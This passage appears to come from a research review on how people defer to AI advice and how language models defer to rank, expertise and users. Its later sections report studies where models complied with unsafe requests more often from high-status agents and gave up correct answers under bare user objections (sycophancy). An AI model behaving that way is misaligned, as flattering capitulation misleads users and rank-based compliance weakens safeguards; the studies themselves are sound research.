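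Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, provide the strongest evidence of specialists deferring too little to AI. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from past patients under four conditions: the image alone, with the AI's estimated probability of each disease, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. They compared every assessment with the combined opinion of five senior chest radiologists.

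The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet access to them did not improve the radiologists' average performance, although access to the clinical history did. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions but combined its information with their own in the wrong way.

The researchers describe the errors as departures from Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In simplified form:

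odds after = odds before × *L*_own × (*L*_AI)^*w*

Here *L*_own is how many times more likely the radiologist's own observations are if the patient has the disease than if they don't, and *L*_AI is the same ratio for the AI's prediction. The exponent *w* is the weight the radiologist gives the AI. If the two sources are independent, *w* should be 1. A lower value means the radiologist undervalues the AI's information, which Agarwal's group calls automation neglect.

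Suppose the prior probability of a disease is 50 per cent. A radiologist sees signs that multiply the odds of disease by four (*L*_own = 4), while the AI's prediction should multiply them by 1/9. The correct odds are then 4/9, a probability of 31 per cent. If she gives the AI half its proper weight, she gets odds of 4 × (1/9)^0.5 = 4/3, or 57 per cent. That is well below the 80 per cent she would estimate from the signs alone. But she still thinks the disease more likely than not, so if the AI is right, she has rejected a correct answer.

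Underweighting alone can't explain why the AI failed to help, because even a small step towards better information is an improvement on average. The second error, which the researchers call signal dependence neglect, is treating the AI's prediction as separate evidence when it is based on the same image the radiologist sees. Suppose she notices a shadow that triples the odds of disease, giving a probability of 75 per cent, and the AI reacts to the same shadow. Its prediction adds no new information, so she should stay at 75 per cent. If she counts it as fresh evidence, even at half weight, she reaches 84 per cent. If her threshold for treatment were 80 per cent, she would treat the patient only because she had counted the same shadow twice.

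A radiologist can give the AI too little weight when it disagrees with them and too much when it agrees. The AI in this experiment was an image classifier from 2019, and a newer system might be accurate enough to raise average performance despite these mistakes. The comparison also relies on expert opinion, since most of these chest conditions have no definitive test. Neither point would remove the two mistakes in reasoning, which an invoice manager could also make. If she and the system both accept an invoice because of the same familiar letterhead, their agreement is little more evidence than one judgment alone.

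### Reliability, workload, confidence and expertise

The heart-sound and mammogram experiments both began with a system that performed well. In many workplaces, staff likewise test new software on a few cases, find it accurate and gradually stop checking it. Early accuracy could explain some of the over-deference in the experiments, but to measure its effect researchers would have to include reviewers whose system was unreliable from the beginning. Algorithm aversion can set in only if people see the algorithm err. The manager may not learn that an invoice was forged until weeks after she approved it, and she may never learn that one she held was genuine.

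Heavy workloads also make reviewers more likely to accept a system's answer. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021), drawing on earlier research, lists high workload, complex tasks and time pressure among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) makes the same claim about clinical settings that demand a lot of attention. Aghion and Tirole's account of overload and urgency is consistent with this. The recent experiments provide little evidence about workload. In the résumé study, for instance, everyone had four minutes, so the results do not show how people would have chosen with more time.

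Agarwal and colleagues found that an AI's predictions improved radiologists' diagnoses when the AI was highly confident and worsened them when it was not. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed the diagnoses of those who were already confident. One possible reason is that confident specialists are more often right, so advice has more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one. A tentative "pay" from the invoice system might therefore be worse than no recommendation if the manager reads it as support for a view she should have kept examining.

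Expertise in the task protects reviewers to some extent. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best, and the physicians in *Do as AI say* agreed with advice more readily when they knew less about the task. Skill with technology may not help. In the grading experiment, the AI label had a clear effect among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who rated their technological literacy highly. It had no clear effect among older teachers, those without postgraduate degrees and those who rated their technological literacy lower. Goulas and colleagues warn that the differences between these subgroups are uncertain. Still, the study does not support giving the job of checking AI output to the most enthusiastic users.

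### Does it help to judge first?

A common remedy is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the system's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think a case through instead of reacting to a suggestion. The aim is to have reviewers examine an invoice, for example, before a recommendation to pay it leads them to look for signs that it is genuine.

The heart-sound study tested the remedy of judging first. According to Neely, physicians who formed a view before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall than those who saw it at once. In the last block, where the system was always wrong and independent judgment should have been most valuable, those who judged first scored 52 per cent and the others scored 65. With only 48 physicians across the groups, chance could account for some of that gap, and one experiment can't establish that judging first does harm,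 but the result does count against treating it as a dependable safeguard. The sounds and the display did not match in that block, so the physicians' first answers may have been uncertain, and people who are unsure of their own answer may welcome a second opinion.

Two other experiments give reason to doubt that answering first protects people. Berger's Air Force sergeants always answered before they saw their partner's choice, and they still switched in about a fifth to a quarter of disagreements. In one version of the radiology experiment, participants read cases without the AI before reading them with it, and Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order affected the quality of their diagnoses. They included that version to check their method rather than to test a remedy, so it is only modest evidence. But their analysis suggests that the remedy might disappoint because answering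 first ensures that the reviewer has an opinion but does not help her judge how much weight the system's opinion deserves, or whether the two rest on the same evidence.

Judging first also takes time, and if the manager had to form her own view of every invoice, the system would save her none. A company could reasonably require it for large payments or a random sample. It would then have a record of what she thought before she saw the recommendation, and could use it to tell a manager who abandons sound judgments from one who never had time to make any.

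Neely recommends a different check, which is to put known errors into the reviewers' ordinary work and count how many they catch. If the company slipped 50 fake invoices into the queue over several months and the manager stopped 30, her catch rate would be 60 per cent, plus or minus about 14 points. The company would also have to count the genuine invoices she stopped, because a manager who rejected everything would catch all 50 fakes. Neely adds that the heart-sound researchers favour monitoring by the organisation, which can compare thousands of decisions. A company that compared 10,000 shortlists might find a racial preference that no recruiter could have seen in four.

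### When the system argues its case

In most of these experiments the system gave only an answer or a probability. Current systems can also defend their answer in conversation, and they are good at it. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI and several groups of humans could change people's views on policy. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which positions to argue, so that they could choose the ones they expected to argue best, and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. They moved attitudes by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group. AI moved them 4.6 points more (95 per cent confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1).

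A convincing argument from an AI system is weak evidence that the system is right. The experiment measured how far people's attitudes moved, not whether they became more accurate, and a system that persuasive could presumably make a good case for a wrong answer too. The result does not show that a reviewer would be talked into approving a forged invoice. The manager can compare the bank details with last year's, whereas participants could not look up the right opinion on a policy. She will also have to answer for the payment, and the participants had nothing comparable at stake. In any case, a shift of a few points would change only the decisions of reviewers who were already close to switching.

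A dermatology experiment is closer to a reviewer's situation because its questions had correct answers. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool that explained its diagnoses in plain language. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 per cent when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points from the same baseline, explanations help laypeople on average only when the AI is right more than 21/(13 + 21), or about 62 per cent, of the time. A good diagnostic tool would easily exceed that accuracy, but its users would still do worse in the cases where they needed to catch an error.

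The physicians did not follow this pattern, perhaps because they could compare the explanation with what they knew about skin disease. The invoice manager has no comparable knowledge about most of her hundred files, so a screen that shows the supplier's old and new bank details side by side is probably safer than a fluent paragraph on why the change is harmless.

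## Does an AI system's title or rank change how people review it?

In most of the experiments described so far, the advice came from an unnamed AI system, but many companies now give their systems a name, a job title and a line manager. Expectation states theory predicts that a more senior title would give a system more influence, if people interpret its title as they would a person's. Few experiments have varied an AI system's rank, and their results conflict.

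### Identical documents with three labels

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Thirty-one per cent said their leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 per cent said their company lists AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart. The paper's hypothetical example is an accounts-payable agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job description and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders and recommends what to do with each, but a human manager must sign before any money leaves the company. It is much like the invoice system in this report's example, except that it has a place in the hierarchy.

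About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers returned for an experiment. They had 20 minutes to check as many as they could of five documents containing planted errors. Human resources managers saw job descriptions and finance managers saw budgets. The researchers randomly assigned each manager one of three accounts of who had drafted them:

- **AI tool:** the manager had recently started using a generative AI tool and had drafted the documents with it.
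- **AI employee:** the drafts came from ALEX-3, a generative AI system that had joined the team six months earlier as the manager's direct report and appeared on the department's chart.
- **Human employee:** the drafts came from Alex, a person with the same reporting line, the same six months on the team and the same place on the chart.

The analysis covers the 813 managers who passed an attention check. Its main measure of review quality is the F1 score:

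F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a manager's flags that marked real errors, and recall is the share of planted errors that the manager flagged. A manager who flags five passages and finds four of ten errors has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.4 and an F1 score of 0.53.

Across the whole sample, calling the system an employee made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. Managers caught about 41 per cent of the errors under the tool label, and the other two labels each changed that by less than half a percentage point. The label did matter among managers whose firms list AI agents on their organisation charts. In the table below, the right-hand column adds the estimated effect to the tool group's average.

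| Managers at firms that list AI agents | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for a second reviewer when asking could cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Share of accountability given to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Share of accountability given to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The F1 score fell by about 7 points, or 16 per cent, and requests for a second reviewer rose by 22 points, or 44 per cent. Almost all managers wanted a second reviewer when nothing was at stake. The researchers had expected most to, so they had also planned a version with stakes. In that version, managers who asked for one won three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more.

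Emma Wiles, the study's lead author, treats the extra requests as shifting responsibility in HRD's trade-press article *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. Under the experiment's rules, though, asking was usually the right choice, because the average manager had caught well under half of the errors. Wiles and colleagues also compared each manager's choice with that manager's performance. At firms that list agents, the two matched about 17 percentage points more often under the employee label than under the tool label. Some of that improvement is automatic, since people who catch fewer errors have more reason to ask for help.

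Whether a company would lose by the change therefore depends on the second reviewer. Suppose the second reviewer finds 37 per cent of the remaining errors, which is the first reviewer's average at these firms under the tool label. Half of the tool group's work goes to a second reviewer, so the company catches 0.37 + 0.50 × 0.63 × 0.37, or about 49 per cent of the errors. Under the employee label, the first reviewer catches only 30 per cent but passes on 72 per cent of the work, and the total is 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.70 × 0.37, again about 49 per cent. The company would find about as many errors under either label, but the employee label would require it to pay for 22 more second reviews per hundred pieces of work. This estimate probably favours the employee label, because a second reviewer who also thinks of ALEX-3 as a colleague might read less carefully. The experiment had no second reviewers,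 so it could not test this.

### Why some accounts give 18 per cent

A later version of the paper, published in July 2026 with the new subtitle *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, still gives a 16 per cent fall in error detection, according to HRD. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* puts the fall at 18 per cent. It summarises a *Harvard Business Review* article by four researchers at the consulting firm, three of whom co-wrote the study.

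The two figures probably measure different things. The 16 per cent is the fall in the F1 score, which also reflects false alarms. BCG's sentence is about the number of errors managers identified, which is recall, and this fell by 7.1 points at firms that list agents. The regression implies that these managers would have caught about 39 per cent of the errors under the tool label, and 7.1 is 18 per cent of 39. This is an inference, because BCG does not show its calculation. Using the group's raw average of 37 per cent would give 19 per cent.

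More seriously, BCG's summary omits the restriction to firms that list AI agents. It attributes the 18 per cent to a study of more than 1,200 managers, the number who answered the survey. A reader could easily conclude that the typical manager checks an "AI employee" less carefully, even though the average effect was close to zero.

### How much weight can the subgroup bear?

If 23 per cent of the 813 managers worked at firms that list agents, the subgroup had about 187 people, or roughly 60 per label. The label's effect on F1 was 0.084 lower at these firms than at the others, with a standard error of 0.039. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to −0.01, so the data are about equally compatible with a difference near zero and one nearly twice the estimate. The evidence is stronger for the corresponding difference in second reviews and weaker for accountability, where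 the results are significant only at the 10 per cent level.

Researchers who examine enough subgroups will find an effect in one of them by chance, and registering a plan in advance guards against this. The registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard et al., 2026), lists the three labels, the outcomes and an expected sample of about 790. Its public part does not mention firms that list AI agents on their organisational charts, and the detailed analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the team chose this subgroup before seeing the results. However, the researchers asked about organisational charts before the experiment began, and they have a reason to expect a difference, because "AI employee" may sound like empty talk to a manager whose company has none.

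Wiles and colleagues randomised the label, but firms chose whether to list AI agents. Those that did were larger and more often in technology or financial services, and their managers used AI more. Something about these firms other than the listing could explain why the label mattered there. The researchers tested daily AI use, the technology sector and company size, and none of them reproduced the pattern. They report no similar test for seniority, although 43 per cent of respondents at listing firms were managers rather than directors or executives, compared with 30 per cent at other firms.

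Besides the title, the descriptions differed in how long the system had been in use. The tool was new to the manager, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and people may reasonably check a new tool more carefully than an established one. This objection is limited, because managers at every firm received the same wording and it made no difference at most firms.

The figures above come from the March 2026 draft, which is marked "preliminary" and dates the experiment to January 2025, a year earlier than the registration does. The finding is best taken as a plausible warning for companies that already treat AI agents as staff, and another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the 16 per cent figure.

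### A colleague nobody can discipline

Wiles and colleagues' explanation is that the label changes whose work the manager thinks she is reviewing. A manager who drafts a budget with a tool regards its mistakes as her own, as she would with a spreadsheet, so she checks it. When the draft comes from an employee, some of the responsibility for its mistakes seems to belong to the employee. That is partly true of a human employee, because the company can retrain, reassign or dismiss someone who is careless. An AI system can't suffer any of these consequences. Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the result, in which people assign responsibility to a party that can't bear it while humans remain answerable for the loss.

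In their interviews, one manager accepted that nobody would give an AI system a poor performance review or withhold its bonus, but still blamed the technology rather than the person using it. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for an MIT research initiative, Krass mentions another company that named its agent Kevin, and people there now ask why Kevin made a mistake.

The paper's explanation fits the results better than an obvious alternative, that managers at firms with AI agents have learned that such agents do good work and sensibly check less. If that were the reason, the employee label should have made these managers more confident in signing off and less interested in a second opinion. Their confidence did not rise significantly, and they asked for more second opinions.

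Two other results fit it less well. Alex's drafts were also someone else's work, yet managers at the same firms scored about 5 points higher on F1 with Alex than with the AI tool, and asked for fewer second reviews. These estimates come from small groups, but they don't suggest that managers relax whenever a subordinate does the drafting. The paper concludes that an AI employee is a hybrid that people treat neither as a tool nor as a person. Its formal comparison of Alex with ALEX-3 adds little support, because it is the same regression with a different reference group.

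At firms with fewer than 1,000 staff, managers shifted about 5.5 points of accountability to the system when it was labelled an AI employee, but their F1 scores hardly changed. So a shift in perceived responsibility may not be enough to weaken their checking. Researchers could test this directly by telling some managers that they alone will answer for any error, then seeing whether the label still has an effect.

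### Superiors and subordinates in an air traffic game

ALEX-3 always ranked below the manager. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, also tested AI teammates that ranked level with or above the person. Their 31 participants played a simple air traffic game, guiding aircraft to a landing strip past a zone of enemy fire while an AI teammate recommended routes. Participants held a two-star military rank, and the teammate had one, two or three stars. The teammate appeared either as a man's face with a spoken greeting or as a silent, machine-like figure. Each participant played 24 rounds of up to 40 seconds. All the teammates had the same error rates, so participants had no good reason to prefer one rank's advice.

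Gall and Stanton counted an accepted recommendation as trust, and anything else as a lack of it. Participants accepted about a fifth of the recommendations. The odds of acceptance were 1.56 times as high for a subordinate's recommendations as for a superior's (95 per cent confidence interval 1.29 to 1.88). At that ratio, a participant who accepted 20 per cent of a superior's recommendations would accept about 28 per cent of a subordinate's. Participants also accepted advice from human-like teammates more often than from machine-like ones. Gall and Stanton had expected people to trust a human-like superior more than a human-like subordinate, as soldiers are said to do, but they found the reverse.

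After each round, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much the teammate was to blame for the errors. They blamed human-like superiors 0.62 points more than human-like subordinates, and this difference was 0.92 points on hard missions. Rank made no significant difference for machine-like teammates. On hard missions, participants blamed a human-like subordinate 0.73 points less than a machine-like one.

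It is seriously doubtful whether participants took in the ranks at all. After every round, Gall and Stanton asked whether the teammate had been a leader or a follower, and the answers were practically the same for all three ranks (*p* = 0.921). They urge caution about any finding on rank. A person might notice three stars and still see no leadership in a teammate that only makes suggestions, so the failed check does not prove that the stars had no effect. But it is unclear what participants thought the stars meant, and one wrote of a "3-star rating", as if they were a review score.

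The study counts ignoring good advice as distrust, but a participant with up to eight aircraft on screen and 40 seconds to land them might ignore it for lack of time. The 8,195 decisions also came from only 31 people, and the regression appears to treat the decisions as independent, which would make the confidence interval too narrow.

Some earlier research is consistent with this. In studies that Gall and Stanton review, people blamed robot supervisors for a joint failure more than robot peers or subordinates. In a maze game, people rated a robot follower as more competent and trustworthy than a robot leader.

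The earlier results on human likeness are mixed. One experiment with the same air traffic game found that a human-like appearance had no significant effect on trust. In another, on a pattern-detection task, people initially trusted human-like agents less than a plain computer, but their trust fell less when the agents performed badly. If that holds in ordinary work, giving the invoice system a face would do the most harm after its accuracy starts to fall, when the manager most needs to notice.

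### Male and female AI advisers

Gender is a status characteristic among people, much as military rank was for the Air Force sergeants. *Humans vs. AI or Women vs. AI?*, a 2026 conference paper, uses expectation states theory to test whether this also applies to AI. In its first experiment, participants worked on a decision task with a human or AI partner presented as male or female. They accepted less influence from women than from men, but as much from a "female" AI as from a "male" AI or a man. A second experiment found no gender gap for AI in either of two types of task.

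A status cue that lowers a woman's influence did not lower the influence of an AI system presented as a woman. The first experiment may have missed a modest gap, since the abstract gives no effect sizes or confidence intervals to rule one out. A second experiment found the same result, which makes a missed gap less likely.

Other experiments have found that people do carry gender bias over to AI. *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI*, LMU Munich's account of a study with more than 400 participants, describes repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Participants exploited AI partners labelled female and distrusted those labelled male about as much as they did human partners with the same labels, though they exploited the "female" AI even more than they did women. *Gender Bias in Perception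 of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025) reports a similar effect in how people see managers.

These findings may be compatible, because the experiments measured different behaviour. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma decides whether to take advantage of a partner, and someone judging a manager decides whether the manager seems fair or capable. Neither has to decide whose answer is correct. People might treat a "female" AI system worse than a "male" one and still take its advice as readily, although none of these experiments tested both. The influence experiments are more relevant to a company choosing a voice for its invoice system, and they suggest that the choice would not affect how often the manager overrules the system.

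### When the system gives the orders

Besides having a title, an AI system can gain authority by telling people what to do. Grace, Son and colleagues (2025) put ChatGPT in the role of an emergency call taker in *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response*. Twenty-five students and university staff with no first-aid training entered a cubicle, one at a time, where a mannequin lay bleeding from a deep shoulder wound. A phone rang, and ChatGPT asked what the emergency was. The researchers had instructed it to ask questions and give "authoritative, lifesaving instruction" until help arrived.

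ChatGPT gave a command in 74 per cent of its turns, while participants never gave one and asked a question in 11 per cent of theirs. The instructions varied between sessions. ChatGPT told 96 per cent of participants to press on the wound, but told 72 per cent to keep pressing. It also suggested that about half move the victim's body, which can be harmful in some cases. In one session, it told the participant to stay on the line until help came and then said goodbye, although she had reported that the bleeding was not slowing, and she said afterwards that it had given good advice.

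Trained evaluators scored the first aid from 1 to 5, and 20 of the 25 participants failed by scoring 2 or less. Those who failed trusted ChatGPT about as much as those who succeeded did, with average ratings of 18.6 and 18.0 out of 25, and were about equally confident in their own ability to cope.

Grace and colleagues suggest that people tend to defer to an AI system that adopts a directive role. Their experiment can't establish this because it had no comparison group that received the same instructions from a system presented as an assistant, or from a human call taker. An untrained person helping someone who is bleeding also has good reason to follow whoever seems to know what to do. Of the participants who failed, 95 per cent had been told to use a cloth and apply pressure, so many may have carried out sound instructions badly rather than deferred too much. The study does show that people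 can fail a task and still be satisfied with the system that directed them, so an employer will learn little about whether a system works by asking reviewers whether they trust it.

### Does higher rank bring more deference?

The evidence does not show that people generally defer more to a higher-ranked AI system. Gall and Stanton's participants accepted less advice from superiors than from subordinates. Participants in the first-aid study followed a system that was in command, but the study had no lower-ranked system for comparison. Wiles and colleagues compared a subordinate with a tool, so they tested the effect of giving a system a position but not the effect of how high that position was.

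Another difference is that an emergency call taker's job implies knowledge that an untrained helper lacks, while three stars on a cartoon shirt imply nothing in particular about routing aircraft. The player could also see the same screen as the teammate. A title may therefore matter mostly when it suggests that the system knows something the reviewer doesn't. "Senior Payments Auditor" would suggest that to the invoice manager more strongly than "Payments Director", even though a director ranks higher.

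The findings are most similar for human-like AI subordinates, whose output people accepted more readily. Managers at firms that list agents caught fewer of ALEX-3's errors than of the tool's, and the air traffic players accepted more advice from a one-star teammate with a human face than from a three-star one. People may find it less threatening to accept a suggestion from someone who can't give them orders, but neither study tested this.

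The two studies conflict on blame. Managers held the system more accountable when it was labelled an employee, whereas players blamed a low-ranked teammate less for hard missions when it had a human face. The difference may come from how the studies measured blame. Wiles's managers divided responsibility for documents they were about to sign off, and had to take points from someone else to give any to the system. The players rated only their teammate, after seeing a score, and may have excused a junior partner for failing at something difficult.

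A company may gain little from calling its invoice system an employee. In Wiles and colleagues' experiment, the label did not make managers more eager to adopt AI or more willing to spend time learning to work with it. Without such a benefit, even a modest risk that people will check the system's work less carefully is a reason to keep calling it a tool.

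## When do AI systems give way to people or to higher-ranked agents?

A job title can affect an AI system as well as its reviewer. If a company writes "Senior Payments Auditor" into an invoice system's instructions, the title becomes part of the system's input and may change how readily it drops a recommendation. Researchers have mostly studied this by having language models talk to each other. They have also measured how often models abandon a correct answer when a user objects.

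### Principals, teachers and unsafe requests

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) tested six language models in 14 pairs of unequal roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. One agent either tried to change the other's mind on a topic such as self-driving cars or made a request that a model ought to refuse. The study varied whether that agent had the higher or lower rank, and used GPT-5 to judge whether it had succeeded.

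| Model | Persuasion, low-status speaker | Persuasion, high-status speaker | Unsafe compliance, low-status speaker | Unsafe compliance, high-status speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
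| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

High-status speakers did slightly better in all twelve comparisons. With GPT-5, higher status led to roughly one more success per 40 persuasion attempts and one more unsafe answer per 45 requests. Some of the requests were harmless, such as "Tell me a dirty joke", and the judge counted partial answers as compliance.

Vijjini and colleagues mark the smaller Llama's 6.1-point persuasion gap as statistically significant, along with a 3.3-point compliance gap for Mistral 7B, which they tested separately. GPT-5's gaps are harder to distinguish from chance. A simple comparison of two percentages would need about 1,700 conversations in each condition for its persuasion gap to be significant, and more than 900 for its compliance gap. For persuasion, the researchers describe ten conversations per role pair. The agreement among the six models is better evidence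 than any single gap, although all six started from the same kinds of opening and were scored by the same judge. Human annotators agreed with that judge about four times in five. Random judging errors would tend to hide a status effect rather than create one.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are less swayed by rank, as the researchers suggest. The persuasion gap was 6.1 points for the smaller Llama and only 1.6 for the larger one, but in the turn-by-turn results the larger Llama's gap was between 5.2 and 5.6 points.

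They also tried to remove the effect by defining it in the models' instructions and telling the models to avoid it. For GPT-5, persuasion fell to 1.8 per cent with a high-status speaker and 1.6 per cent with a low-status one, and compliance fell to 0.3 and 0.2 per cent. The smaller Llama changed much less. High-status speakers still persuaded it 20.7 per cent of the time, and low-status speakers 15.8 per cent.

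The instruction mainly made GPT-5 more resistant to all speakers. It barely changed the relative advantage of high-status speakers, who succeeded 1.16 times as often as low-status ones before the instruction and 1.13 times as often after it. Companies want that resistance for unsafe requests, but an invoice system that resists all persuasion would also ignore a manager with a good argument.

In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini attributes the effect to imitation, saying that models learn from human conversations and copy their dynamics. In the experiment, however, agents talked to other agents, and the "principal" had no power to discipline the "teacher". An invoice system usually isn't assigned a role like these, and its manager is a person. The experiment shows that a stated rank can shift a model's behaviour slightly, but not how much a real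 manager's rank would.

### Berger's experiment with two language models

Barkett's thesis adapted the experiment with Air Force sergeants to language models. Two models each rated how positive a film review was, on a scale from 0 to 1. Barkett then told them their ranks, showed each model both ratings and let it revise its own. A model counted as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's by more than 0.01. Each condition had about 500 trials.

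The stronger model was GPT-4.1-nano and the weaker one GPT-3.5-turbo, both well behind current systems.

| Pair | Ranks given | How often the first model deferred | How often the second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the stronger model | First senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| Two copies of the stronger model | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| Stronger first, weaker second | Stronger senior, weaker junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
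| Stronger first, weaker second | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| Stronger first, weaker second | Stronger junior, weaker senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Stronger first, weaker second | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |

Rank alone had a modest effect on the junior copy, which deferred 15 points more often than at equal rank. The senior copy deferred 18 points less often, and the gap between the two was 35 points.

The wording mattered. In a pilot, Barkett described the partners' credentials without saying whose judgment took precedence, and the gap was only 6 points, which could be due to chance. The later version called one model the team leader and told the other to give the leader's judgment significant weight, so a model that deferred may simply have been following instructions. The Air Force sergeants deferred slightly to a captain without anyone telling them to.

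Barkett concludes that capability mattered more than rank, citing trials in which the models had equal rank. The weaker model deferred to the stronger one in 78 per cent of these trials, while the stronger model deferred to a copy of itself in 44 per cent. But the stronger model deferred to the weaker one almost as often (76 per cent), which would be surprising if models yielded to superior ability.

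A simpler explanation is that two copies of a model often give the same rating, and by Barkett's definition neither can defer when they already agree. Different models disagree more often, so they have more chances to defer. Counting only the trials that began with a disagreement would test this explanation.

The most useful result for a company is that the stronger model deferred about 76 per cent of the time at equal rank, but only 37 per cent when Barkett told it that it was senior. The weaker model's behaviour did not change.

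Both models had read the same review, so neither knew anything the other didn't. A human reviewer often knows things the system doesn't. Suppose the invoice manager objects to 20 recommendations and is right about 15 of them because suppliers have told her things that aren't in the file. If the system gave way 76 per cent of the time, regardless of who was right, about 13 of the 20 decisions would end up correct. At 37 per cent, only about nine would. If she were right about just five, about seven would end up correct at the higher rate and eleven at the lower, so the title would help. These numbers only illustrate the trade-off, because Barkett counted any small shift as deference, whereas an invoice system defers only if it changes "pay" to "hold".

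*Belief in Authority* (2026) supports the idea that authority influences others by making its holder less willing to change position. In twelve-turn conversations between agents running on GPT-4o or DeepSeek R1, agents with authoritative roles kept their positions, while ordinary agents were willing to change theirs. Expert roles, and roles that others would admire, had more influence than roles with a formal right to command. Authority had no effect when its holder gave a neutral answer.

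### Experts, friends and other AIs

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) claims that language models side with human experts over other AIs, even when the experts are wrong. Bajaj and Tiganj gave four models 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three sets, covering reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment. Before answering, a model read that a number of friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was right half the time, whatever its supposed source.

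With nine unanimous sources, the models gave the wrong answer they had read at these rates:

| Questions | Wrong answer from "experts" | Wrong answer from "other language models" |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

The models would have made some of these mistakes anyway. On reading comprehension, they got 10 to 12 per cent of questions wrong when they saw nobody else's answer, but the expert label more than doubled the rate of wrong answers.

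In a second experiment, one human source and one language model disagreed. When the human was an expert, the four models changed their original answer on only 7 to 13 per cent of questions, but 81 to 95 per cent of those changes went towards the expert. When the human was a friend, most changes went towards the other language model, so the models did not prefer humans as such. The study did not test an expert AI source, so it cannot separate deference to humans from deference to expertise.

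Whether the models deferred too much is also debatable. Anyone who believed the label should follow nine unanimous experts almost every time, because nine independent specialists rarely make the same mistake. The models had no way to know that these "experts" were right only half the time. For a company, the problem with a label is that anyone can write one. A forger could add "approved by our tax specialist" to an invoice, and the system might give the claim weight without checking that the specialist exists.

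*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms but usually bet on the algorithm when they had to choose. Even in the task where algorithms did worst, predicting heart disease, the models picked the algorithm 53 per cent of the time and the human 35 per cent. The study tested older models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3. Employers should test how a system acts on conflicting advice, because asking it whom it trusts may give the opposite answer.

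### Giving up a correct answer

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with its user even when that makes its answers less accurate. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. The models answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to every option.

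This let them separate how firmly a model holds its answer from how far an objection moves it:

gap = ln *p*(own answer) − ln *p*(suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose the invoice system gives "hold" a probability of 90 per cent and "pay" 10 per cent, a gap of 2.2. The manager's suggestion to pay has a push of 1.5, which reduces the gap to 0.7 and leaves "hold" the more likely answer at 67 per cent. If "hold" had started at 70 per cent, the gap would have been 0.85 and the same push would have changed the answer.

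A model that rarely changes its answer may give the user's view just as much weight as one that often does. It starts out favoring its own answer more strongly over the alternatives, so the user's view is less likely to change that answer, whether it is right or wrong.

Yao and colleagues then challenged correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," giving no reason or alternative. Released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly. They still gave up between 6 and 52 per cent of the fifth they held most firmly, depending on the model.

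Objections that named a wrong answer had a larger effect. When the researchers put "I think the answer is B" before a question, trained models followed it on 12 to 52 per cent of the questions they would otherwise have got right. When the user sent the same sentence after the model had answered, models followed it on 61 to 100 per cent. Most models gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as doubtful ones. The released version of Qwen 2.5 was an exception, changing only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

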